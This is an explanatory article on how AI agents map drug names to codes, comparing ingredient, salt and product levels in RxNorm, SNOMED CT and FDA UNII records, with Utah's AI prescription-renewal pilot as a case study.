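# Choosing the level of drug identity for AI agents: ingredient, salt or product

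## Turning a drug name into a code

Drug normalization maps a drug name, as written, to one code in a standard terminology. A drug terminology is a published catalogue of medicines in which every entry has an identifier that software can store and compare. The National Library of Medicine (NLM) produces RxNorm, a widely used terminology for medicines in the United States. RxNorm identifiers are called RxCUIs. Hospitals and pharmacies have long depended on such codes, and AI agents now do too. An agent is a program in which a language model reads text, calls outside tools such as databases, and carries out a task in several steps.

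Codes are necessary because drug names vary so much. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* lists five source entries for the same tablet of naproxen, a common painkiller, including "NAPROXEN 250 mg ORAL TABLET", "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD" and one with @ signs between the words. A program that compares the entries letter by letter will treat them as five different drugs. RxNorm groups all five under one RxCUI, 198013, with the standard name "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet". A hospital system and a pharmacy system that both store 198013 can exchange a medication list without first agreeing on a spelling.

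About 60% of the drug names that the National Library of Medicine (NLM) receives get a standard RxNorm name, and the rest are either outside RxNorm's scope or too ambiguous. NLM's *RxNorm Technical Documentation* describes a typical ambiguous record, in which one attribute indicates an ordinary oral tablet, another indicates an extended-release tablet, and the name may conflict with both. NLM's editors commonly give such a name its own code and keep it separate from similar-looking names whose meaning is clear. An agent that reads a hurried note or a blurred label faces the same kind of ambiguity, usually without an editor to resolve it.

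Suppose a patient writes "metoprolol succ er 50" in a message to a clinic. Metoprolol is a blood-pressure drug, and the agent must first turn those words into a code. A dosing reference then uses the code to look up the usual and maximum doses. An interaction checker compares it with the codes of the patient's other medicines, and an ordering system turns it into a prescription that a pharmacist can fill. If these tools receive only the code, they can't check it against the patient's words, so a mistake in the first step passes into all the later ones.

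Developers use "grounding" to mean tying what a language model says or does to entries in an outside source, here a drug terminology. Normalization is the part of grounding that deals with drug names. A model that writes a code from memory can give the wrong code or make one up. Requiring it to choose from a list of entries retrieved from RxNorm prevents made-up codes, but it can still choose the wrong entry. Grounding also doesn't settle whether to identify a drug by ingredient or by salt, because "metoprolol" and "metoprolol succinate" are both entries, and an agent that returns either has grounded its answer.

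### Salts, esters, hydrates, stereoisomers and formulations

Two packages that people call by the same drug name can differ in chemistry or manufacture, and the literature on drug coding often uses the terms for these differences.

A salt forms when an acidic or basic drug molecule pairs with an ion of opposite charge. Manufacturers often prefer the salt because it dissolves, crystallizes or keeps better than the bare molecule. Fluoxetine hydrochloride, the substance in Prozac capsules, is a salt of fluoxetine.

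An ester forms when an acid bonds chemically to an alcohol group, so the added part is attached more firmly than the partner in a salt. Hydrocortisone acetate, found in some anti-itch creams, is an ester of hydrocortisone.

In a hydrate, water molecules occupy fixed places in the drug's crystals. The antibiotic in amoxicillin capsules is usually amoxicillin trihydrate, which has three molecules of water for each molecule of amoxicillin.

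Stereoisomers have the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space, like a left and a right hand. The allergy drug cetirizine (Zyrtec) is an equal mixture of two mirror-image forms, and levocetirizine (Xyzal) contains only one of them.

A formulation is the finished preparation that a manufacturer makes from the substance, such as a tablet, cream or injection, including its other ingredients and speed of release. The antidepressant bupropion hydrochloride comes as an ordinary tablet and as a tablet that releases the drug over 24 hours, and both contain the same salt.

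### Identity level and collapse

Whether such a difference leads to a separate code depends on the terminology and on which part of it a program uses. The identity level is the degree of detail at which a terminology counts two drugs as the same. RxNorm, for example, has separate codes for fluoxetine and fluoxetine hydrochloride. A program that compares these codes treats records of the two as different drugs, unless it first maps both records to the parent ingredient, fluoxetine. A parent ingredient is the base substance to which a terminology links salts and other modified forms. RxNorm also has codes for whole products with their strength and dose form, and the UNII system of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has codes for individual substances, including salts.

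Moving down these levels can lose detail as well as add it, as the naproxen example shows. Two of the five strings under 198013 name naproxen sodium, a salt, and the other three name only naproxen. NLM counts all five as having the same meaning "at a certain level of abstraction". The product code therefore gives more information than the ingredient code about strength and dose form, but it does not show whether the original entry named the salt. RxNorm keeps the source strings, so a program could look them up, but an agent that has stored only the code cannot tell which of the five it started from.

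Collapse means replacing a more specific code with its parent's code, so that different forms of a drug share one code. The anti-inflammatory drug diclofenac is a good example because US pharmacies sell it as several salts.

| Salt | A product that contains it | Parent ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Diclofenac sodium | Delayed-release tablet | Diclofenac |
| Diclofenac potassium | Immediate-release tablet | Diclofenac |
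| Diclofenac epolamine | Skin patch | Diclofenac |

In mathematical terms the step from the first column to the last is a function. Call it *f*. Then

*f*(diclofenac sodium) = *f*(diclofenac potassium) = *f*(diclofenac epolamine) = diclofenac.

Each salt has exactly one parent, and several salts share it, so *f* is many-to-one. Software can always compute *f* because the terminology stores a link from each salt to its parent. Given only "diclofenac", however, a program can recover at most the set of all three salts, and the parent code gives it no basis for choosing among them. Even that set is incomplete, since one manufacturer has sold capsules of diclofenac as the free acid. A program therefore can't tell from a parent code alone whether the product contained the plain substance or somebody dropped the salt along the way.

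A program can guess the salt when it is missing. In a hypothetical clinic, 80 of every 100 diclofenac prescriptions are for the sodium salt, 15 for the potassium salt and 5 for the epolamine patch. A program that always chose sodium would be right 80% of the time, but that figure would not show that every patient taking one of the other two forms would get a wrong record every time.

Recovering the salt from an ingredient code takes additional information. The word "patch" identifies the epolamine salt among the three products in the table, but "50 mg tablet" could mean either the sodium or the potassium salt. Telling those two apart takes a brand name, the words "delayed-release" or a look at the label. The loss is permanent only if the agent has discarded the original text. Storing the name as written beside the code takes a few bytes and allows it to be coded again.

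The same one-way relation exists further down, between products and packages. The National Drug Code (NDC) identifies a drug product down to its package. According to the National Library of Medicine, one product code in RxNorm may have several NDCs, such as for different package sizes, but each NDC should belong to only one product code. A pharmacy can therefore work out the product from the NDC, but it can't work out which package it dispensed from the product code alone.

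### Prescription renewals in Utah

One AI system has had to deal with drug identity on real prescriptions since the beginning of 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), a news release dated January 6, introduced a program in which the health technology company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Utah runs the program as a regulatory sandbox, meaning the state doesn't enforce certain rules while a company tests a technology. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once by up to 12 more.

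The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It works from a list of about 190 medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Under the agreement, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterward. From then on, they check 5 to 10% a month.

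As of July, doctors were still reviewing every order, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked for a halt. The volume seems modest. From January through September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests, according to figures that the broadcaster KUER published in October and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites. Utah has kept the program but dropped two drugs from the list, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November.

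Under the agreement, a renewal begins when the patient photographs the prescription label or pill bottle and the software reads the drug name and dose. The software then queries Surescripts, a national network for prescription data, and if a more recent prescription has a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor. Next, the software confirms the exact drug name, dose, frequency and route, and checks the patient's other medicines for interactions. A renewal that passes goes to the pharmacy. On October 5, Utah announced a second refill pilot, run by August AI. August AI's software also compares each request with Surescripts data and screens for interactions, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

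Doctronic may renew only drugs on the approved list, which names drugs at different levels of identity. The version attached to the agreement lists "Metoprolol" with no salt, but also "Ferrous Sulfate", which is a salt, "Omega-3-acid Ethyl Esters", which are esters, and "Lidocaine patch", which is a formulation. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, the list for patients, has separate lines for cetirizine and levocetirizine but puts two brands, Lopressor and Toprol-XL, on a single metoprolol line. Lopressor tablets contain metoprolol tartrate, while Toprol-XL contains metoprolol succinate in a slow-release tablet.

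The drug name on a bottle of Toprol-XL therefore has to be handled in two ways. To check whether the drug is eligible, a person or a program has to reduce metoprolol succinate to metoprolol, because the list has nothing more specific. To write the renewal, the system needs the succinate salt, the strength and the extended-release tablet form. If it had kept only the code that matched the list, it could not specify which of the two products the pharmacy should dispense. Both lists give names without codes, so they don't show how Doctronic's software stores a drug.

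Listing drugs by ingredient can also obscure a safety rule. The program excludes injectables, but the medroxyprogesterone entry includes both Provera, a tablet, and Depo-Provera, an injection. An ingredient name doesn't specify the formulation, so the software or the reviewing doctor has to apply the exclusion separately.

### Which level to keep

Anyone who builds such a system has to choose which identity level the agent should keep. One simple option is to always store the ingredient, because almost any written drug name is enough to identify it, and records from different places will then match. The other is to always store the most specific code, because software can compute the parent ingredient from the salt whenever a task needs it.

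The two answers fail on different inputs. If a doctor writes "metoprolol succinate" and the agent stores only metoprolol, it loses the salt that the doctor specified. If a patient writes "metoprolol 50 mg", which fits both a tartrate and a succinate tablet, the agent would have to guess the salt to assign the most specific code. A workable rule has to handle both cases and account for what the codes at each level contain, which in RxNorm is less obvious than the names of the levels suggest.

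## How RxNorm separates ingredients, salts and products

A concept in RxNorm is a single meaning, identified by an RxCUI. An atom is one name from one source, so the five naproxen entries under RxCUI 198013 are five atoms of one concept. According to the National Library of Medicine, each atom has its own identifier, the RXAUI, and belongs to exactly one concept. Software that checks whether two records refer to the same drug should therefore compare RxCUIs and ignore RXAUIs.

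When a concept's meaning is clear, the National Library of Medicine (NLM) gives it a standard name and labels that name with a term type, a short code for the kind of thing it describes. NLM's *Appendix 5* lists 19 main term types, and a concept can have only one of them. The digits of an RxCUI don't encode the term type, so a program can't tell from the numbers alone that 20610 is a substance and 1014678 is a tablet. An agent has to store the term type with each RxCUI or look it up before using the code.

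### Cetirizine at six levels

Cetirizine has an entry at each of the levels that matter most for this choice. *Comparing the representation of medicinal products in RxNorm and SNOMED CT* (Nikiema and Bodenreider, 2019) uses it as the main example and gives these codes.

| Term type | What the name contains | Entry | RxCUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient (IN) | The base substance | Cetirizine | 20610 |
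| Precise ingredient (PIN) | A specified form of the ingredient | Cetirizine hydrochloride | 203150 |
| Multiple ingredients (MIN) | Two or more ingredients in one preparation | Cetirizine / Pseudoephedrine | 352367 |
| Clinical drug component (SCDC) | Ingredient and strength | Cetirizine hydrochloride 10 MG | 1011480 |
| Clinical drug form (SCDF) | Ingredient and dose form | Cetirizine Oral Tablet | 371364 |
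| Clinical drug (SCD) | Ingredient, strength and dose form | Cetirizine hydrochloride 10 MG Oral Tablet | 1014678 |

NLM defines an ingredient as "a compound or moiety that gives the drug its distinctive clinical properties" (a moiety is part of a molecule). Ingredient names generally follow the United States Adopted Names, the country's official generic names. A precise ingredient is a specified form of an ingredient, usually a salt or an isomer, and "may or may not be clinically active".

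The entry for multiple ingredients covers combination products. NLM normally builds it from the clinical drug form, so it lists base ingredients. For example, the 12-hour tablet Cetiri-D contains cetirizine hydrochloride and pseudoephedrine hydrochloride, but its entry is "Cetirizine / Pseudoephedrine". In the rare case where a preparation combines two forms of the same base, NLM builds the entry from the clinical drug instead, because the base name alone could not distinguish the two forms.

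A clinical drug component such as "cetirizine hydrochloride 10 MG" has no dose form, so nobody prescribes it. Nikiema and Bodenreider describe these entries as essentially navigational, meaning that software passes through them to get from one level to another.

### Two routes from the tablet to the ingredient

When NLM creates a full product name, it also creates any of the more general names that don't yet exist, as the National Library of Medicine explains in its account of how it builds RxNorm. A program that starts from the tablet can therefore always move up to the ingredient. For cetirizine it has two routes:

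1014678 (tablet) → 1011480 (salt and strength) → 203150 (salt) → 20610 (ingredient)

1014678 (tablet) → 371364 (ingredient and dose form) → 20610 (ingredient)

On the first route, the tablet *consists of* the component, the component *has* a *precise ingredient*, and the precise ingredient is a *form of* the ingredient. These steps remove the dose form, then the strength, then the salt. On the second route, the tablet *is a* cetirizine oral tablet, which *has* cetirizine as its *ingredient*. The first step removes both the strength and the salt, because clinical drug forms name the base ingredient.

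RxNorm's levels therefore can't be ranked on a single scale of detail from ingredient to product. "Cetirizine Oral Tablet" adds a dose form to "Cetirizine" but doesn't specify the salt, as "Cetirizine hydrochloride" does, so the tablet code and the salt code can't replace each other. A program that ranks all RxNorm codes by detail will sometimes lose the salt when it moves to a code it treats as more detailed.

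How much this matters depends on the drug. Plain naproxen and naproxen sodium both come as ordinary tablets, so they share a clinical drug form. Metoprolol tartrate and metoprolol succinate tablets have different clinical drug forms, but only because the succinate tablet is extended-release, since the names of those forms don't include the salt.

Even the full product name can omit the salt. Nikiema and Bodenreider point out that clinical drugs and their components are named by the substance in which the strength is expressed, which may be the salt or the base. Cetirizine tablets are named by the salt, but tablets of the antidepressant escitalopram are named by the base. They contain escitalopram oxalate, yet *Escitalopram oxalate 10 mg Oral Tablet*, a page on a website that republishes RxNorm entries, lists the standard name as "escitalopram 10 MG Oral Tablet". The data attached to a product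 can still include the salt. On the same website, *Escitalopram 5 mg in 5 mL Oral Solution* lists 353108 as the code for the active ingredient and 321988, plain escitalopram, as the code for the active moiety. An agent that reads only the standard name will miss the active ingredient code.

NLM stores these links in the RXNREL file, where each row has two codes and a relation that runs from the second code to the first. One sample row lists 334291, then 259711, with the relation "consists_of", which means that 259711 consists of 334291. A program that reads the row from left to right mistakes the component for the product and will search in the wrong direction for a salt.

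### The "precise" types

Three newer term types put the salt and the dose form in the same name. The National Library of Medicine (NLM) had announced them by 2022 but postponed them "until further notice" in the NLM Technical Bulletin's *RxNorm October 2022 Monthly Release* (2022). NLM offered test files in its *July Release* (2023). It added the types to RxNorm on September 5, 2023, according to its *RxNorm Release Notes* (2023).

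| Term type | Full name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SCDFP | Clinical drug form precise | Warfarin sodium Oral Tablet |
| SCDGP | Clinical drug group precise | Warfarin sodium Pill |
| SBDFP | Branded drug form precise | Warfarin sodium Oral Tablet [Coumadin] |

"Pill" here is a dose form group, a wider category than "Oral Tablet". NLM links each "clinical drug form precise" to the older clinical drug form, the full product and the substance in which the strength is expressed. A program can now go from a 5 mg warfarin sodium tablet to "Warfarin sodium Oral Tablet" and drop only the strength. Previously, it would have lost the salt too.

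These entries exist only if a related full product name expresses its strength in a precise ingredient, as it does for cetirizine hydrochloride tablets but not for escitalopram tablets. The full product name uses the substance that the strength refers to, so these entries include a salt only if the product name already does.

In a combination, the rule can apply to one ingredient and not the other. One of NLM's examples, "bisoprolol fumarate / hydrochlorothiazide Oral Tablet", combines a salt with a drug that has no salt in its name. An agent therefore can't assume from the word "precise" in the term type that every ingredient in the name is a precise ingredient. Copies of RxNorm from late 2023 may also have gaps, because NLM expected that matching names from its sources to the new types would take several months after the release.

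### One step in RxNorm, a chain in SNOMED CT

Hospitals outside the United States often use SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology supported by a consortium of more than 40 countries. It covers diseases and procedures as well as drugs. To compare its model of medicines with RxNorm's, Nikiema and Bodenreider matched the types of entry and their defining features by hand.

RxNorm allows one step of modification. A precise ingredient links to an ingredient and can't have modified forms of its own. In SNOMED CT, a "modification of" relation links a salt or ester to its base substance, which can itself be a modification of another substance, through any number of steps.

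Hydrocortisone sodium succinate, an injectable steroid, has two layers of this kind. Hydrocortisone succinate is an ester of hydrocortisone, and the sodium compound is a salt of that ester. SNOMED CT's model has room for the chain

hydrocortisone sodium succinate → hydrocortisone succinate → hydrocortisone,

and a program could follow it for one step, removing the sodium and keeping the ester. RxNorm's model has room only for a direct link from each modified form to hydrocortisone. A program that starts from the sodium salt and follows RxNorm's links has no intermediate point at which to stop.

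SNOMED CT's definition of a clinical drug also records the precise active ingredient separately from the substance in which the strength is expressed. It can therefore record that a tablet contains escitalopram oxalate and that its strength is 10 mg of escitalopram. An RxNorm clinical drug name can include only one of these substances.

SNOMED CT and RxNorm also differ in how they handle combination products. SNOMED CT has one code for products containing cetirizine, with or without other drugs (108655000), and another for products containing only cetirizine (775140005). RxNorm has only 20610, which can stand for the substance or for the class of all products that contain it. An agent that retrieves every product linked to 20610 has to filter out combinations with pseudoephedrine to get products containing only cetirizine.

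Because of this double meaning, an RxNorm ingredient often corresponds to two SNOMED CT entries, typically a substance and a medicinal product. For example, a republished entry for escitalopram, *RxNorm · IN · 321988*, maps to two SNOMED CT codes. An agent that translates between the terminologies must choose the code the receiving system expects.

Nikiema and Bodenreider compared the SNOMED CT and RxNorm models and concluded that SNOMED CT is more rigorous, that RxNorm is simpler but leaves more unstated, and that the two are largely compatible. They left the translation of RxNorm's actual entries for later work, so their study shows where a translation can go wrong but not how often it does.

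### Where the ingredient level keeps forms apart

Collapsing drugs to their ingredients doesn't remove every difference in form. Citalopram, another antidepressant, is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, and escitalopram is one of them. The FDA's *ESCITALOPRAM* record lists "(S)-Citalopram" among the drug's names. Chemically, escitalopram could be a precise ingredient under citalopram, since NLM describes isomers as typical precise ingredients.

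RxNorm instead treats escitalopram as an ingredient, with the code 321988. *RxNorm 261342* gives the code 2556 for the active moiety in an old entry for Celexa oral solution, a citalopram product. Collapsing escitalopram oxalate to its ingredient therefore gives escitalopram, not citalopram, which is fortunate because doctors dose the two drugs differently.

RxNorm treats menthol the opposite way. The *RxNorm Semantic Concepts Index*, on the website that republishes RxNorm entries, lists "menthol, (+)-" (1648123) as a precise ingredient. That name specifies one mirror-image form, and a program that moves up to the ingredient loses that detail. Isomers that companies market under their own generic names are good candidates for separate ingredients, but a program should check the term type rather than rely on the chemistry.

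The same unevenness affects research that collapses codes on purpose. In *A framework for assessing the consistency of drug classes across sources*, Winnenburg and Bodenreider (2014) replaced every precise ingredient with its ingredient to match drugs between two classifications. That was sensible for their purpose, since atorvastatin belongs to the same class whether a source lists it as atorvastatin or atorvastatin calcium. But this step would still leave citalopram and escitalopram as two drugs.

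RxNorm treats some mineral salts as ingredients rather than as forms of another ingredient. Potassium chloride is one, and the *RxNorm Semantic Concepts Index* lists calcium glubionate (25806) as another. In diclofenac sodium, the diclofenac relieves the pain and the sodium only forms the salt. But patients take potassium chloride for the potassium, and the chloride can matter too, so neither part is an obvious parent ingredient.

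A developer might try to reproduce RxNorm's ingredient level by deleting words such as "sodium", "chloride" and "hydrochloride" from drug names. This correctly turns "diclofenac sodium" into "diclofenac", but it also turns "potassium chloride" into "potassium", which no longer distinguishes it from potassium citrate, a treatment for certain kidney stones. Following RxNorm's stored links avoids this error.

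How RxNorm classifies liposomal products is harder to predict from NLM's definitions. A liposome is a microscopic bubble of fatty material that encloses a drug and changes how it spreads through the body. Doxil, a cancer medicine, contains doxorubicin hydrochloride in liposomes, while the ordinary injection contains the same salt without them. The liposomal version could count as a separate ingredient, a specified form of doxorubicin or a different dose form.

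A program can check any pair of products by following the links from each one to its ingredient and comparing the two ingredient RxCUIs. If they differ, collapsing to the ingredient keeps the products distinct. If they are the same, the agent must keep a more specific code and should confirm that this code distinguishes the liposomal product.

### Release forms and prefixes

RxNorm treats how fast a tablet releases its drug as part of the dose form, so neither the ingredient nor the precise ingredient includes it. It first appears in the clinical drug form, where extended-release and ordinary tablets have different codes. The duration appears only in the full product name. NLM once had separate dose forms for 12-hour and 24-hour tablets, but it merged them and moved the duration to the front of the name. For example, "Bupropion 300 MG 24 hour Extended Release Tablet [Wellbutrin]" became "24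 HR Bupropion 300 MG Extended Release Tablet [Wellbutrin]".

NLM calls a prefix such as "24 HR" a quantity factor. The clinical drug form includes only an ingredient and a dose form, so 12-hour and 24-hour bupropion tablets share one code at that level.

Quantity factors can also give a volume or a number of puffs. With a volume, simple multiplication converts a concentration into the amount in a container, as Nikiema and Bodenreider show:

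1 mg/mL × 2 mL = 2 mg.

The same calculation can mislead an agent that ignores the unit. For a weekly clonidine patch, RxNorm lists a rate of 0.00833 mg per hour and a quantity factor of 168 hours. Multiplying them gives about 1.4 mg, the amount the patch delivers in a week. For a 24-hour bupropion tablet with a listed strength of 300 mg, multiplying by the hours is meaningless because 300 mg is already the amount in the tablet.

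Some names match an RxNorm entry with no quantity factor, and such an entry may not describe anything a pharmacy can dispense. The inhaler "Flovent Diskus, 100 mcg" comes with either 28 or 60 doses. RxNorm has a code for each size and a third code, 1360216, for the inhaler without a size. NLM marks the standard name under this third code as non-prescribable. A patient who writes "Flovent Diskus 100" has given enough detail for a medication list but not for an agent to choose the package.

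Two products can also have the same ingredient, strength, dose form and duration but need different codes. NLM distinguishes them by adding another prefix, called a qualitative distinction, to the full product name. Zyban, which helps people stop smoking, is a 12-hour bupropion hydrochloride tablet of 150 mg, and a bupropion tablet of the same description treats depression. Zyban's name therefore begins with "Smoking Cessation", and its code is 993954. No level above the product records this difference in intended use.

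Other prefixes describe the product itself, such as "Sugar-Free" for a cholestyramine powder and "Microencapsulated" for certain potassium chloride tablets. NLM continues to add prefixes. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *RxNorm September 2025 Monthly Release* (2025) introduced "Home Admin" for a version of the nasal flu vaccine FluMist.

A month earlier, the National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Release Notes* (2025) had introduced the prefix "Hyponatremia" (low blood sodium) to separate two uses of tolvaptan tablets. Samsca treats hyponatremia and Jynarque treats a kidney disease, and both come in strengths of 15 and 30 mg. Users had asked for new codes to distinguish the generic versions. The 15 mg generic with the prefix now has the code 849827, and the one without it has 2719335. The much lower number suggests that 849827 is the older code and once covered both uses. If so, a record from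 before the change may now appear to specify hyponatremia when the prescription did not.

SNOMED CT's model has no counterpart to these prefixes. Nikiema and Bodenreider show that ordinary and sugar-free cholestyramine in RxNorm map to the same SNOMED CT drug. They thought losing this kind of distinction was unlikely to cause clinically significant errors. That is plausible for sugar, but they wrote before the tolvaptan split, which NLM made because people working with the codes needed it.

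### How many entries each level has

The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Release Notes* (June 1, 2026) report more clinical drugs than ingredients, and about four times as many ingredients as precise ingredients. The table's last column comes from the library's *RxNorm Current Prescribable Content Release Notes* (2026), which cover a smaller set that approximates the prescription drugs on the US market and some common over-the-counter ones.

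| Term type | All active entries, September 2023 | All active entries, June 2026 | Prescribable set, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient (IN) | 14,171 | 14,641 | 5,805 |
| Precise ingredient (PIN) | 3,423 | 3,637 | 1,921 |
| Clinical drug (SCD) | 17,134 | 17,563 | 12,055 |

If each precise ingredient belongs to one ingredient, at most 3,637 of the 14,641 ingredients can have one, so at least 11,004 (75%) have none. In the prescribable set, the figure is at least 67%. For these substances, an agent's search for a precise ingredient will correctly return nothing. These counts don't measure how often the problem of salts arises in practice, because a rare extract counts the same as a common blood-pressure drug.

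Product codes also go out of date more often. The June 2026 release has more obsolete clinical drugs (20,254) than active ones, but no obsolete ingredients or precise ingredients. NLM never reuses a retired RxCUI, and since 2009 it has kept a file that maps retired product and pack codes to their replacements where possible. Dietary supplements and other items outside RxNorm's scope can also have RxCUIs, but NLM warns that those codes can change at any time.

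## How UNII codes separate salts from active moieties

A Unique Ingredient Identifier (UNII) identifies one defined substance and, unlike an RxCUI, never stands for a product. The FDA began building the system in 2006 because no other code system met its needs, and it can issue a UNII for anything "from an atom to an organism".

A substance's official name can differ between countries. Switzer (2022), in *What are UNIIs and How Do You Get Them?*, gives the example of a drug that helps some people with multiple sclerosis walk. Its American generic name is dalfampridine and its international one is fampridine. It also has a chemical name (4-aminopyridine), a company code (EL-970) and brand names, but only one UNII, BH3B64OKL9.

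*Global Substance Registration System* (Peryea, Southall and colleagues, 2020) reports over 1,000 names in the public data that belong to more than one substance. "Lime" can mean calcium oxide (C7X2M0VVNH) or the fruit (8CZS546954). "Azithromycin", an antibiotic more likely to appear on a medication list, can mean the hydrated substance (5FD1131I7S) or the one without water (J2KLZ20U1M), because naming conventions inside and outside the United States differ on whether the name has to mention the water.

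### From a defined structure to a meaningless code

The FDA generates UNIIs with the Global Substance Registration System (GSRS), software it developed with the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), part of the National Institutes of Health. The software follows ISO 11238, an international standard for identifying the substances in medicines. Under the standard, a registration system collects the properties that define each substance and assigns it a unique identifier. One central system generates the identifiers so that regulators in different countries can share them.

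Whoever registers a substance first chooses one of six types: chemical, protein, nucleic acid, polymer, mixture or "structurally diverse", which covers materials such as plants and live vaccines. The type determines what the definition must contain. A chemical needs a structure, including the arrangement of its atoms in space. A protein needs its sequence, and a plant material may need the part of the plant and the time of harvest. NCATS's *Global Substance Registration System (GSRS) User Guide* (2021) includes a search for duplicates in its instructions. An expert then reviews whether the definition is valid and unique before the substance gets its UNII.

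Software can calculate a code called the InChI key from a chemical's molecular structure, but keys and substances don't always match one to one. Among the 73,122 chemicals in the July 2020 data, Peryea and colleagues found 5,617 with two or more InChI keys, and 1,244 keys that two or more substances shared. They concluded that a workable process for identifying substances needs expert review at its center.

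A UNII is ten letters and digits that encode nothing about the substance. It stays the same when somebody corrects the substance's record, so software can store it for years. But nobody can tell from two UNIIs that one substance is a salt of the other, so an agent has to look up the relation.

GSRS has some deliberately vague entries, such as "Fish, unspecified" (code 1PIO77PW2X), which is too vague for a manufacturer to use for an ingredient but useful for recording a fish allergy. But the UNII for a drug's base name refers to one specific chemical. Unlike RxNorm's ingredient code, it doesn't also cover the drug's products, which may not contain the unmodified molecule.

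### One drug, five codes

Fosphenytoin (brand name Cerebyx) is an injectable drug for seizures. It is a prodrug, meaning that the body converts it into the active drug, in this case an older seizure medicine called phenytoin. Together, the two drugs and their modified forms have five UNIIs.

| Substance | What it is | UNII |
|---|---|---|
| Fosphenytoin | The free acid, before it forms a salt | B4SF212641 |
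| Fosphenytoin sodium | A salt with two sodium ions | 7VLR55452Z |
| Fosphenytoin sodium heptahydrate | The same salt with seven molecules of water | 9X1NTA9SRP |
| Phenytoin | The drug that the body makes from fosphenytoin | 6158TKW0C5 |
| Phenytoin sodium | The sodium salt of phenytoin | 4182431BJH |

For a basic drug such as metoprolol, the first row would be the free base instead of the free acid. The first two codes come from the FDA's *Fosphenytoin* and *Fosphenytoin Sodium* records, and the last comes from its *Phenytoin Sodium* record. The hydrate's code comes from *Fosphenytoin Sodium Heptahydrate* on NDCList, a website that republishes FDA data.

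The water in the hydrate is a large part of its weight. Fosphenytoin sodium has a molecular weight of 406.24 and water about 18.02, so the share of water is

(7 × 18.02) / (406.24 + 7 × 18.02) ≈ 23.7%.

A name can hide the difference between a dry salt and its hydrate. An older quality standard from the US Pharmacopeia (USP), *Fosphenytoin Sodium*, allows between 21.7% and 25.7% water. That range fits the heptahydrate, although water isn't in the title. Yet the FDA lists "Fosphenytoin sodium [USP monograph]" as a name for 7VLR55452Z, whose formula contains no water. A program that matches the name will choose the dry salt even if the powder is the hydrate. The difference no longer matters once the powder is dissolved, but a person who weighed out the hydrate as if it were the dry salt would be off by almost a quarter.

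The codes have no meaning, so the relations between substances have to come from links in their records. The NCATS record for fosphenytoin sodium has separate headings for "active moiety" and "parent (salt/solvate)" because these can be different substances. (A solvate is a crystal that contains molecules of a solvent, such as the water in a hydrate.) Removing the sodium gives the parent, fosphenytoin, but the active moiety is phenytoin.

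A program has to select the relationship by its type, because a record can contain many others. The record for neratinib, a cancer drug, has 37 relationships, according to Peryea and colleagues. Some link to its salts, and others to the enzymes it interacts with.

### The UNIIs on a product label

Drug companies submit US labels to the FDA as Structured Product Labeling, a format that includes coded fields for the product as well as the text that doctors read. The National Library of Medicine publishes these labels on the DailyMed website. Glenmark's *Fosphenytoin Sodium injection, for intravenous or intramuscular use* (2026) has three UNIIs for its single active ingredient.

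| Field | Substance | UNII |
|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient | Fosphenytoin sodium | 7VLR55452Z |
| Active moiety | Phenytoin | 6158TKW0C5 |
| Reference substance for the strength | Phenytoin sodium | 4182431BJH |

The active ingredient is the substance the manufacturer put into the vial, so this field does not correspond to RxNorm's ingredient level. The active moiety is nested inside this field, and an agent can read both codes without working out the chemistry. The label also has UNIIs for water and the other inactive ingredients, in fields with the same structure but a different class code. A program that collects every UNII without checking the class code would list water as one of the patient's drugs.

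RxNorm's parent for this drug is fosphenytoin itself, which has no UNII in the label's product data. A program therefore can't find the parent by choosing among the label's codes.

### Two definitions of active moiety

Phenytoin is the active moiety here because the FDA's drug approval regulations (21 CFR 314.3) define the term as the molecule or ion responsible for the drug's action, excluding any added parts that make the drug an ester, a salt or another noncovalent derivative. The FDA's environmental regulations (21 CFR 25.5) use the same definition.

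USP's chapter on drug names, chapter 1121, has a very similar definition but leaves out the word "ester". It removes only the parts that make the drug a salt or another noncovalent derivative, such as a complex. An ester's added part is attached by a covalent bond, in which atoms share electrons, so it stays under USP's wording. The definitions give these results for four drugs.

| Drug | Type | Active moiety, FDA definition | Active moiety, USP definition |
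|---|---|---|---|
| Diclofenac sodium | Salt | Diclofenac | Diclofenac |
| Hydrocortisone acetate | Ester | Hydrocortisone | Hydrocortisone acetate |
| Hydrocortisone sodium succinate | Salt of an ester | Hydrocortisone | Hydrocortisone succinate |
| Fosphenytoin sodium | Salt of an ester | Phenytoin | Fosphenytoin |

The choice of definition makes no difference for ordinary salts. For a salt of an ester, such as hydrocortisone sodium succinate, USP's definition stops one step earlier, at the ester rather than at hydrocortisone. SNOMED CT allows for the same intermediate substance in its chain from hydrocortisone sodium succinate to hydrocortisone.

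Neither definition fits prodrugs exactly. USP also describes the active moiety as responsible for the drug's action, but fosphenytoin does little until the body converts it into phenytoin. Applying the FDA's definition takes some judgment too. Under one of the names in the FDA's record, fosphenytoin is a phosphate ester of 3-(hydroxymethyl)-5,5-diphenylhydantoin, which is phenytoin with a small extra group. Cutting the ester bond removes the phosphate but leaves that group, which the body then sheds as formaldehyde. Software that calculated active moieties by cutting off ester groups would therefore get this drug wrong, so the label's coded link is a safer source.

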